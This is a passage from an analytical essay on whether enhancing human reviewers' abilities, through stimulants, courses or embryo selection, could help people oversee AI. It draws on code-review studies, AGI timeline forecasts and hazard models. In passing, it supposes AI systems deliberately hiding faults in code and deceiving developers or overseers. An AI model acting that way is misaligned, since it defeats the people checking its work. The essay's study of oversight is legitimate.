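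A moderate gain in persuasive skill would not have closed the gap. Within each group of human persuaders, the standard deviation between individuals was only about 0.7 points, so a gain of half a standard deviation would add about a third of a point, less than a tenth of the gap.

The AI models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made them write short messages at human speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from volume. A company could set similar limits on how an AI system addresses its overseers, who would at least have time to check each claim, though they would still need to know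 how.

### More work than people can read

The volume of AI output is a problem even when an AI system isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting) at a mid-sized software company. The company's chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

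Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Human review became less common and less thorough.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

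Reviewers commented on more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025, but the number of pull requests had grown faster. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, while the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. To get back to 39 percent, reviewers would have had to comment on 121, or 86 percent more than they did. An enhancement that let every reviewer work 5 percent faster would have added about three, raising the share from 21 percent to 22. The number of pull requests was growing by almost 9 percent a month on average, which would have cancelled out that gain in less than three weeks.

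A more able reviewer might also find more faults in the code she reads. Suppose reviewers catch six of every ten serious faults in the pull requests they review and none in the rest. If they review 89 percent of pull requests, they catch 53 percent of all serious faults. If they review 68 percent, they catch 41 percent. Enhancement that raised their success rate from six in ten to seven in ten would bring that 41 percent up to 48 percent. That would be a very large effect for any available method, but it would make up for only about half of the loss from reviewing fewer pull requests.

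The loss may matter less than this suggests. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise at the company, and soon after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the human comments may never have prevented many serious faults, in which case improving the human reviewers would do little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss defects that nobody had found yet. A fault that an AI system had deliberately hidden would probably be one of them.

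This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets, but others face the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes organisations in which AI-assisted work arrives faster than people can review it, leading to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review. It also cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds of human review than human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

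A reviewer's ability might matter most in choosing what to read. If a tenth of the pull requests contained nearly all the serious faults, a reviewer who could recognise that tenth would need to read little else. The habits taught in the one-hour forecasting course might help reviewers choose.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments improved overseers' abilities and then measured how well they checked an AI system's work. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest, but they coached their debaters to persuade. The effect of a drug or training course on human oversight therefore has to be estimated indirectly, as with the one or two percentage points implied by the numeracy results.

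An experiment on court cases shows how researchers could run a direct test. Courts can issue a default judgment against someone who never responds to a lawsuit if the claimant's documents meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants received training and then worked in separate rooms, with or without recommendations from an AI assistant. Each person reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases, with ten minutes for each, and a website recorded their decisions, time taken and confidence.

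A trial of enhancement could keep this format but use AI-written code in place of court documents and professional code reviewers in place of novices. The researchers would plant faults in some of the code so they knew the right answers. Each reviewer would work one day on a stimulant and another on a placebo, without knowing which was which. A separate group would take an hour's course on common faults in AI-written code, and a control group would spend the hour on something unrelated.

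The researchers would need to count good code that reviewers rejected as well as faults they caught, because a drug that merely made people more suspicious would increase both. They should also record how confident reviewers are, since people on stimulants may overrate their own performance.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual standard of significance, the number of faults that each group must examine is about

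n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that the two groups catch. Detecting an improvement from 60 to 65 percent takes about 1,470 faults per group, or about 120 reviewers with 12 faults each. Detecting an improvement from 60 to 62 percent, which is nearer to what the numeracy results suggest, takes about 9,300 faults and nearly 800 reviewers. The formula treats every decision as independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so comparing separate groups would take even more people. Testing each reviewer both with and without the drug would reduce the number.

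The code should come from AI systems of several strengths, to show where people fall on the curve that Engels and colleagues describe. If the drug helped reviewers catch faults from weaker systems but not from the strongest, the reviewers were probably below the floor when checking the strongest system's work. Another group of untreated reviewers should get twice as much time or work in pairs, because a company could make either change immediately and without drugs.

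## Forecasts: whether enhancement would arrive in time

A child selected as an embryo today could not work as a reviewer for about two decades, whereas a company could pair up its existing reviewers tomorrow. Whether that child could ever help depends on how soon AI systems outperform people at nearly everything, and forecasts of that date differ by more than twenty years.

### How long each method takes

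| Method | Time until it can help | If started in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | About 90 minutes | The same day |
| One-hour course on the job itself | An hour, plus the time to write it | 2027 |
| Year of further study | 1 year | 2028 |
| Embryo selection | 20 to 25 years after birth | 2047 to 2052 |
| Iterated embryo selection, if laboratories could begin in 2037 | About 3 years of breeding and pregnancy, then 20 to 25 years | 2060 to 2065 |

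A child conceived in early 2027 would be born that autumn and turn 25 in 2052. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the *HIA and X-risk* posts, thinks such a child could contribute before 25. In *New cause area* (2026), posted as TsviBT, he suggests 15 to 20 years, because the mathematician John von Neumann was making significant contributions at about 20. But von Neumann was one of the ablest people of his century, and a child who gains five or six IQ points from embryo selection will probably need as long as other researchers do.

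Benson-Tilsen doubts that large gains would come sooner in adults, even though there would be no wait for children to grow up. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people with different genes, but nobody has comparable data on ways of changing an adult brain. Each test on a volunteer would take perhaps a year and yield a single result. He expects this kind of research to take decades unless somebody funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. His forecast is a guess about work that has barely begun, and it does not apply to the small gains that drugs and courses offer now.

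### What the forecasters predict

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

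The group's dates have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates then barely changed until November.

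The method behind the August forecast shows how sensitive such dates are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that companies could do without engineers once the speed-up reached twenty times. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

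log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months from August 2026. That gives mid-2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly because researchers he trusts did.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's November report on Anthropic that AI alone had raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times normal. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Several extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations do not independently confirm one another, because several start from METR's estimate, which outsiders cannot fully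 check.

Other writers who take the same report seriously are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people. The magazine adds that most of the AI safety community still expects such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The trends behind the early dates imply that next year AI will do tasks that take a person years. Naam rejects those trends, citing AI's lower scores on real work.

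Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, gave later dates on 26 July 2026. The median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which must pass a text conversation test, do well on SAT mathematics and a language test, and learn an old video game. The median from about 1,900 people was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also fool judges who spend two hours trying to expose it as an AI, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

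The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). In April and May, the institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

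### Why these are different events

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. An AI system could take over AI research without being able to build a model car, and it could do both while experts still argued over whether it beat most lawyers. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things and treating what "could" happen as what will happen. Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It admits that its members had not previously agreed on whether to allow for government intervention.

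The institute's 2050 comes with a different condition, that AGI arrives this century at all. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of AGI by 2050 without that condition:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

| Forecast | Event | Date | Age of a child conceived in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 | Unborn or newborn |
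| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 9 or 10 months |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | About 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Agreed AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 19 or 20 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Agreed AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 22 or 23 |

The surveys also differ in what their participants knew. Neither Metaculus's July forecasters nor the institute's panel had seen METR's November report, which helped move Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the institute's dates are probably too late, but a report on one company's progress at checkable tasks is a weak reason to move them all the way to 2027.

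Human ability could stop mattering before or after any of these events. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If people still controlled AI systems twenty years after AI had taken over research, more capable overseers might still be useful. If people lost control within a year, a child born in 2027 would grow up too late to help, even if no panel had yet agreed that AGI existed.

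### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) answers the objection that AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world shortly after its creation, so in his argument enhancement has to help before AGI arrives. He concedes most of the objection, writing that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

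He replies that nobody should be very confident it will come that soon. Today's systems learn from far more data than people need and are worse at producing good new concepts. He thinks most of their rapid progress came from copying skills that people had already recorded. If so, developers may still lack some of the ideas they need for AGI. He also expects AI to speed up coding more than it speeds up the most important research.

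METR's findings at Anthropic count partly against that last point. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions more direct evidence from preliminary results, which suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at picking promising ideas, or "research taste". Those tests, like METR's, used tasks with checkable answers, so they do not settle whether AI systems can find the missing ideas that Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

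### The constant-hazard model

His central argument needs only a modest chance that AGI comes late. Suppose that in every year in which AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same probability *h* of arriving. Statisticians call *h* the hazard. The chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is

(1 − h)^t

If some form of help would prevent disaster as soon as it became available, having it at year 40 instead of year 50 saves the world in exactly those cases where AGI comes between the two dates. The benefit is therefore

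(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

At a hazard of 5 percent, this is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent, it is 0.015 − 0.005, or about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen gives these figures. The table adds two other hazards and the chance that AGI has not arrived by year 25, when a child selected now could be starting research.

| Yearly hazard | Median time to AGI | Chance of no AGI by year 25 | Benefit of help at year 40 instead of 50 |
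|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 60% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 28% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 7% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.4% | 0.01 |

A 2 percent hazard roughly matches the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and a 10 percent hazard roughly matches Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system. The dates that Lifland and colleagues give imply a hazard so high that both results would round to zero.

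Benson-Tilsen used a more detailed version in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022). In that model, once someone invents a method of amplifying intelligence, the enhanced children take 20 years to grow up. They then work through ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each, so the problem is solved about 40 years after the invention. At a 5 percent hazard, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 reduces it by 1.8.

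The same model can compare embryo selection with a course for adults. At a 5 percent annual hazard, a course that takes a year to organise has a 95 percent chance of being in time, against 28 percent for a selected child who needs 25 years. To be worth the same, embryo selection would have to do 3.4 times as much good as the course, or 12.5 times as much at a 10 percent hazard.

### What the model assumes

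*The benefit of intervening sooner* assumes that AGI is certain to be disastrous without help, that the help is nearly certain to succeed eventually, and that work on enhancement does not change when AGI arrives. It describes these assumptions as simplifications. Relaxing the first two makes the benefit much smaller. If AGI had a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and enhanced people had a 20 percent chance of preventing it, the benefit would fall from 5.2 points to 0.3.

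Whether the help succeeds depends on how able the people are, and Benson-Tilsen argues for strong enhancement. In a discussion below his *FAQ*, he says his target is to let parents give a child an expected IQ of about 175, which would still be within the human range by Agar's definition. For average parents that is a gain of 75 points, ten times what they could expect from choosing the best of ten embryos. A gain of 7 points wouldn't necessarily bring a tenth of the benefit, because safety research may depend on a few people of exceptional ability.

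The third assumption could be wrong in either direction. More able people might work on AGI and make it arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the prospect of a more able humanity might instead weaken the case for building AGI, since its developers justify it by promising abundance. He presumes this effect is not very large.

A constant hazard also poorly describes what many people believe. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. This implies a hazard of about 24 percent a year until 2030 and 13 percent a year after that. A falling hazard makes sense because each year without the milestone is evidence that current methods are missing something.

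A falling hazard can rescue much of Benson-Tilsen's conclusion. Suppose someone thinks that present methods will probably lead to AGI, and gives this a 70 percent chance, with a hazard of 30 percent a year. She gives a 30 percent chance to a missing idea that keeps the hazard at 2 percent. Her median date for AGI is little more than three years away. But the chance that AGI has not arrived by year 25 is

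0.7 × 0.7^25 + 0.3 × 0.98^25 = 18 percent

and having help at year 40 instead of year 50 is worth 2.4 percentage points. With a constant hazard and the same median, the chance of no AGI by year 25 would be only half a percent. What matters for embryo selection is therefore how much probability a forecaster leaves for the 2050s and later, which a median date of 2027 or 2032 does not reveal.

### How long a pause would have to be

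A pause in AI development would give slow methods more time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". In the hazard model, a pause of *p* years at the start raises the chance that AGI has not arrived by year 25 to (1 − h)^(25 − p).

| Length of pause | Chance of no AGI by year 25, 5% hazard | Chance of no AGI by year 25, 10% hazard |
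|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 7% |
| 2 years | 31% | 9% |
| 5 years | 36% | 12% |
| 10 years | 46% | 21% |
| 20 years | 77% | 59% |

A two-year pause adds only 2 or 3 percentage points to the chance that a child selected now would be in time. For an even chance, the pause would have to last about 11 years if the hazard is 5 percent a year and 18 years if it is 10 percent. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to last about 23 or 24 years. These figures assume that the pause holds everywhere and that the hazard afterwards returns to its old level. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns of a hardware overhang, in which faster computers accumulate during the pause and make AI more dangerous once development resumes.

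An extra year or two would be much more useful for enhancing adults. If a Superhuman AI Researcher were otherwise due at the end of 2027, a two-year pause would extend the time to prepare from one year to three. A company could use that time to run a proper trial of stimulants and courses on its code reviewers and then train the rest of its staff in whatever worked.

Benson-Tilsen supports a pause as a top priority, but asks what people would do with it. He compares it to bailing water out of a boat, which is wasted effort unless someone also patches the hull. He argues that if enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. The hazard model gives the same result, because either change removes one year in which AGI could arrive before enhancement can help.

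Waiting decades would also have drawbacks. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises an argument by Nick Bostrom about life expectancy. Everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically, and superintelligence might bring that improvement. Bostrom finds that the best delay is typically months or a few years. Longer delays are justified only if safety research advances at an intermediate rate. If it advances quickly, the risk soon falls, and if it advances very slowly, waiting achieves little.

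About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.5 billion would die during a 25-year moratorium, and superintelligence might have prevented an unknown share of those deaths. This matters less to people who care mainly about whether humanity survives. For them, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues, delay is worthwhile if the risk from AI is high compared with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting 25 years would add about 2.5 percentage points of risk, and the moratorium would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to be worthwhile.

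### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Even people who accept the hazard model can think enhancement is a poor use of money. Riccardo Zucco, replying to *New cause area*, called it a highly indirect strategy because it means raising cleverer people and hoping they will solve the problem, when donors could pay for work on AI safety directly. He would treat enhancement as a secondary investment, and suggested making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement faster.

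Benson-Tilsen answered that after about a decade of working on making AGI safe, he had concluded that the problem is extremely hard and that more resources barely help at the moment. He would put the next dollar into a global ban on AGI research or into amplifying intelligence. This is one researcher's judgment, and he calls it controversial. It is weaker if safety researchers can learn from today's systems.

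His other argument is that hardly anyone works on enhancement for this purpose. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on amplifying human intelligence. If progress in each field grew with the square root of the number of people working on it, the third person would add about 35 times as much as the 3,000th. The advantage would disappear if progress in AI safety were worth 35 times as much as the same amount of progress in amplifying intelligence, which is a plausible view for anyone who expects AGI within ten years.

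Being early in a small field also helps only if the work can go faster. Money can speed up laboratory research, but it cannot make children grow up faster. In Benson-Tilsen's detailed model, the solution comes about 40 years after the invention, so help would arrive at year 40 if the method existed now and at year 50 if it took ten years to invent. He acknowledges that a speed-up of five or ten years may not be plausible. If enhancement works, bringing help forward from year 40 to year 39 reduces the risk by 0.7 percentage points at a 5 percent annual hazard and by 0.2 at 10 percent. A sceptic need only believe that the same money would reduce the risk more if spent on safety research or on securing a pause.

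Clinics already offer ordinary embryo selection, so funding cannot make it arrive sooner. Extra money could only go toward persuading more couples to use it, paying for those who cannot afford it, or improving the scores used to rank embryos.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives some support to work whose benefits arrive late. If AI takes over AI research only around 2045, people concerned about safety will have had two more decades to understand the problem and accumulate resources, and they may have more money than good ways to spend it. Most kinds of work could wait until then, but an enhanced child would still need about 20 years to grow up, however much money was available. That is a reason to begin enhancement early if anyone is going to rely on it. Even so, a child conceived in early 2027 would be only 18 at the end of 2045.

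Some donors are already interested. In April 2026, Benson-Tilsen invited researchers to propose projects for a grant round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*). But supporting the field has drawbacks besides the expense. In a comment on *New cause area*, huw argued that any discussion resembling eugenics drives people away from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, and damages the movement's work on global health. Benson-Tilsen replied that the technology should serve parents' choices and that he opposes eugenic policies. A course for code reviewers would not raise huw's objection, and its backers would know within months whether it had worked.

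## Arguments that the choice is radical enhancement or none

A course for code reviewers is worth backing only if small gains in human ability are worth having. Someone who expects AI to outperform everybody at nearly everything may doubt that they are, and reason as follows:

1. Against superhuman AI, enhancement is worth having only if it closes the gap in ability between people and AI.
2. Moderate enhancement cannot close that gap.
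3. So moderate enhancement is not worth having, and people should choose radical enhancement or none.

None of the writers discussed below defends the argument in exactly this form, but several accept parts of it.

Moderate enhancement almost by definition cannot close the gap with superhuman AI, because superhuman AI outperforms the best humans and moderate enhancement leaves a person no more able than the best humans have been. But this argument applies only to tasks at which AI is superhuman. METR found that people are still ahead of AI at designing new tests of AI systems, so a small gain in that ability would add to their lead.

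The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that enhancement is worth having only if it closes the gap with superhuman AI. Anyone who accepts that claim should also apply it to radical enhancement.

### Whether radical enhancement could close the gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human enhancement within the normal range could not matter against superhuman AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for their book, they compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. A horse that keeps up with a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would build it well after the car, even if they had started up to twenty years before cars went into mass production.

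Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, retells Agar's example of a pharaoh building a pyramid, which helps explain why the machine comes first. The pharaoh could pay for drugs and robotic limbs to make his labourers stronger, or for machines to cut and haul the stone. The machines are the better investment because anything attached to a labourer has to work with muscles and nerves that nobody designed for it.

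As a rough check, the table uses the earlier figures for AI's progress to estimate how long different gains would delay when AI overtakes a person, if the whole gain carried over to speed. Those figures include a guess that one SD of ability makes a person 2.3 times as fast at METR's tasks, which equals 1.2 doublings of an AI system's time horizon.

| Gain | IQ points | Delay if AI doubles every 131 days | Delay if AI doubles every 7 months |
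|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten embryos | 7.3 | 11 weeks | 4 months |
| From 100 to Benson-Tilsen's target of 175 | 75 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Upper limit for ten rounds of iterated selection | 130 | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |

Someone with an IQ of 230 would be far more intelligent than any human who has lived, yet at the recent pace AI would overtake her less than four years after it overtakes an average person. It would also be decades before she was ready to work. So while AI development continues, requiring enhancement to close the gap rules out radical biological enhancement too, which supports "none" rather than "radical or none".

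Electronic implants would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information to the brain in a form it absorbs well. To do better, an implant would have to write knowledge into a person's existing thoughts and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores them. Even if an implant let a person control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

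An implant that did the thinking itself might keep up with superhuman AI. According to the review of Agar's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar imagines a chess player whose brain contains a chip with the abilities of Deep Blue. She could compete with Deep Blue on equal terms, but Agar thinks she would lose what Kasparov gained by developing his talent over many years. Such a chip would also do little for oversight, because somebody would still have to check what it was doing.

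### Keeping pace at work

Danaher is more hopeful about keeping up. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, he starts from the conservative view that people have reason to keep what they now value even if something better might replace it. He thinks automation threatens three things people value: work, democratic government that citizens can understand, and personal achievement. Drugs and implants could help protect all three, so he concludes that conservatives, who usually oppose enhancement, should give it priority.

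One of his examples is a surgeon whose hospital is about to replace her with robots that are more precise and never tire. The hospital could have invested instead in drugs that steadied her hands, reduced her fatigue and helped her absorb new medical knowledge. She would then have kept work that gives her life much of its meaning, and patients would still have had better care.

This could work while the robots are only slightly better than she is. Once the gap widens, the hospital has to accept worse results for its patients or let her go, and none of the drugs now available would change that for long. Danaher also relies on enhancement improving general abilities, which are useful in all three areas, while each automated system does only one kind of job. He acknowledges that this advantage will last only until somebody develops machines with general intelligence.

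Danaher's case is stronger for government. He describes a system at the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles that compared drivers' photographs to find false identities. When it found two suspiciously similar faces, it automatically sent a letter cancelling the driver's licence. No official could compare photographs that fast, even with enhancement. But to challenge a cancellation, a driver needs to understand how the system reached its decision about her, not match its speed. Danaher suggests that better concentration and reasoning, together with education about automated systems, would help people understand such decisions. A moderate gain could therefore be useful here even though the system would still be faster.

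Danaher considers the objection that automation may outpace enhancement, because automation advances quickly while the enhancements available today have modest effects. He replies that a greater threat gives conservatives even more reason to prioritise enhancement. That does not follow, because a greater threat makes an effective remedy more valuable but doesn't make enhancement any more likely to work. It is also an equally good reason to prioritise restricting automation, though Danaher thinks restrictions will be hard to achieve because so many laws and business interests favour automation.

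### A gain fixed at birth

Selecting an embryo raises a child's ability once, while AI keeps improving. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) describes a similar problem among people. A person whose parents selected or edited her as an embryo keeps the level of enhancement that was possible that year, and later progress in the same technology cannot directly help her. If enhancements improved as quickly as phones and computers, each group of children would soon face younger rivals with much greater abilities. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. Sparrow thinks that period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. He concludes that people might rationally prefer a ban on enhancements that nobody can update.

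Embryo selection will probably not improve that quickly. Even with much better polygenic scores, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 10 points instead of 7, so a child selected today would trail those selected later by only about 3 points. Sparrow accepts that becoming obsolete this slowly might be tolerable.

He sets aside the possibility of runaway technological progress and considers only other people as rivals. But AI fits his assumption of rapid improvement better than any method of enhancing people. A selected child might not have even two or three years at the top, because AI could surpass her before she left school.

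Sparrow also describes a dilemma for parents, who could get a better enhancement by waiting but will miss the chance if they wait too long. If the purpose is to help with AI, waiting looks like a mistake. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, a five-year delay makes the child 23 percent less likely to grow up before it arrives. The gain from selection would have to rise from 7 points to about 9 in that time to make up for the delay.

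How much a fixed gain is worth against AI depends on whether it is a positional or an absolute good, a distinction Sparrow uses. A positional good is valuable only in comparison with what others have, such as being slightly better than the other candidates for a job. An absolute good is valuable whatever others have. For example, if seven more IQ points let a woman understand a proof she otherwise couldn't, she still understands it after AI systems learn to write better ones.

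If an AI system takes over her profession, her gain loses its positional value, but its absolute value lasts longer. That absolute value may shrink in oversight, where the work becomes harder to judge, but not necessarily in research on a particular safety problem.

Adults can update some of their advantages. A reviewer who takes a course this year on how AI systems hide faults in code can take another next year, when the systems have found new ways to hide them.

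### Enhancement to solve the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to augment people, although they think augmented humans could never keep up with superintelligence. They hope that abler people will work out how to build AI that shares human goals, a problem known as alignment. On another page of the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that today's researchers cannot do this, because those who believe they have found a solution are not reliably right, just as alchemists were often wrongly sure they understood how to make gold. They also think handing the problem to AI would not help, because nobody could tell whether its proposed solution was safe.

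Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann, who might notice when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will need that kind of ability to get superintelligence right the first time, since a mistake would be fatal.

They add that this is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even greatly augmented researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough to win a race against AI companies. The work would take many of them years or decades, so governments would first have to stop the companies. The gap between humans and AI would then stop growing, and the researchers would need enough ability to solve alignment but wouldn't have to match the AI that the companies would otherwise have built.

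Benson-Tilsen also hopes that strong amplification will help people solve alignment, but his *FAQ* describes another aim, which is to make AGI unnecessary. People want AGI because some problems seem to need more intelligence than humans have. Humans who became intelligent enough could solve those problems themselves. They might also find a way to maintain a ban on AGI, or develop better methods of amplification. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues that nobody would need to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing.

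Small gains in human intelligence would not persuade people to forgo superhuman AI. People are unlikely to give up hope of an AI-designed cancer cure because the next generation will have an average IQ of 107. Large gains might not persuade them either, because companies also want AI that costs less than human workers, runs around the clock and is available decades before any enhanced child could finish school.

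In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen describes the strong amplification he wants as an increase of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. Most people with such gains would still be within the human range, as would a child with his target IQ of 175, so Agar would class these enhancements as moderate. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein would be near the boundary of that range, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the enhancement they want as modest.

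These writers ask for large gains that take people to about the top of the human range, an option that the choice between radical enhancement and none leaves out. They and someone who would settle for five points disagree about how much ability the problem requires.

### Whether greatly enhanced people would be safe

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks going much further would be dangerous. He considers a plan to create people with IQs of perhaps 300 or more by using laboratory-made eggs and sperm, genetic selection, gene editing and artificial wombs together. He estimates that if each person cost about $100,000, a trillion dollars would pay for ten million a year. He expects that such people could not transform science and the economy for 40 to 50 years. Everyone else would then depend on their decisions, so somebody would first have to make sure they meant well.

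Millidge thinks radically enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can read much of an AI system's written reasoning, control what it learns from, copy it, and return it to an earlier version if it misbehaves, but they can do none of this with a person. Each enhanced person would also need to have the right character, whereas all copies of an AI system are the same. Geneticists could not learn from existing people how genes affect character at an IQ of 300, because nobody has ever had one. And people are known to lie, plot and abuse power.

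Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that augmented people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, while an AI that merely sounds human may have very different motives. They accept that a small group of extremely able people might try to seize power. To guard against this, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in well-designed institutions.

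Part of the disagreement is about how enhanced the people in question are. Someone slightly more able than Einstein probably has much in common with him, but nobody knows whether the same is true of someone with an IQ of 300. Millidge's comparison with AI is less convincing, because inspecting an AI system helps only if the methods can catch one that is trying to deceive its developers. Differences between people can also be an advantage, since ten million people are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw, as copies of one AI system certainly would.

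Moderate enhancement largely avoids the problem. A woman who has an IQ of 150 because her parents selected her as an embryo is no harder to supervise than anyone else with an IQ of 150, and schools, employers and courts have long experience with such people. Millidge's objection is therefore a reason to prefer moderate enhancement to radical enhancement.

### What people would lose

Agar rejects radical enhancement because of what the people who underwent it would lose. In his view, activities have external goods, such as the prize money a chess player wins, and internal goods, such as the experience of planning an attack. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he argues that many of the experiences people value most depend on having roughly human abilities. People care about Jane Austen's novels because they learn about human beings from them. A radically enhanced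 reader might find the novels worthless, along with much else she had loved. Agar thinks someone with his values would be unwise to become a posthuman or a chimpanzee, though he does not think either is inferior to humans.

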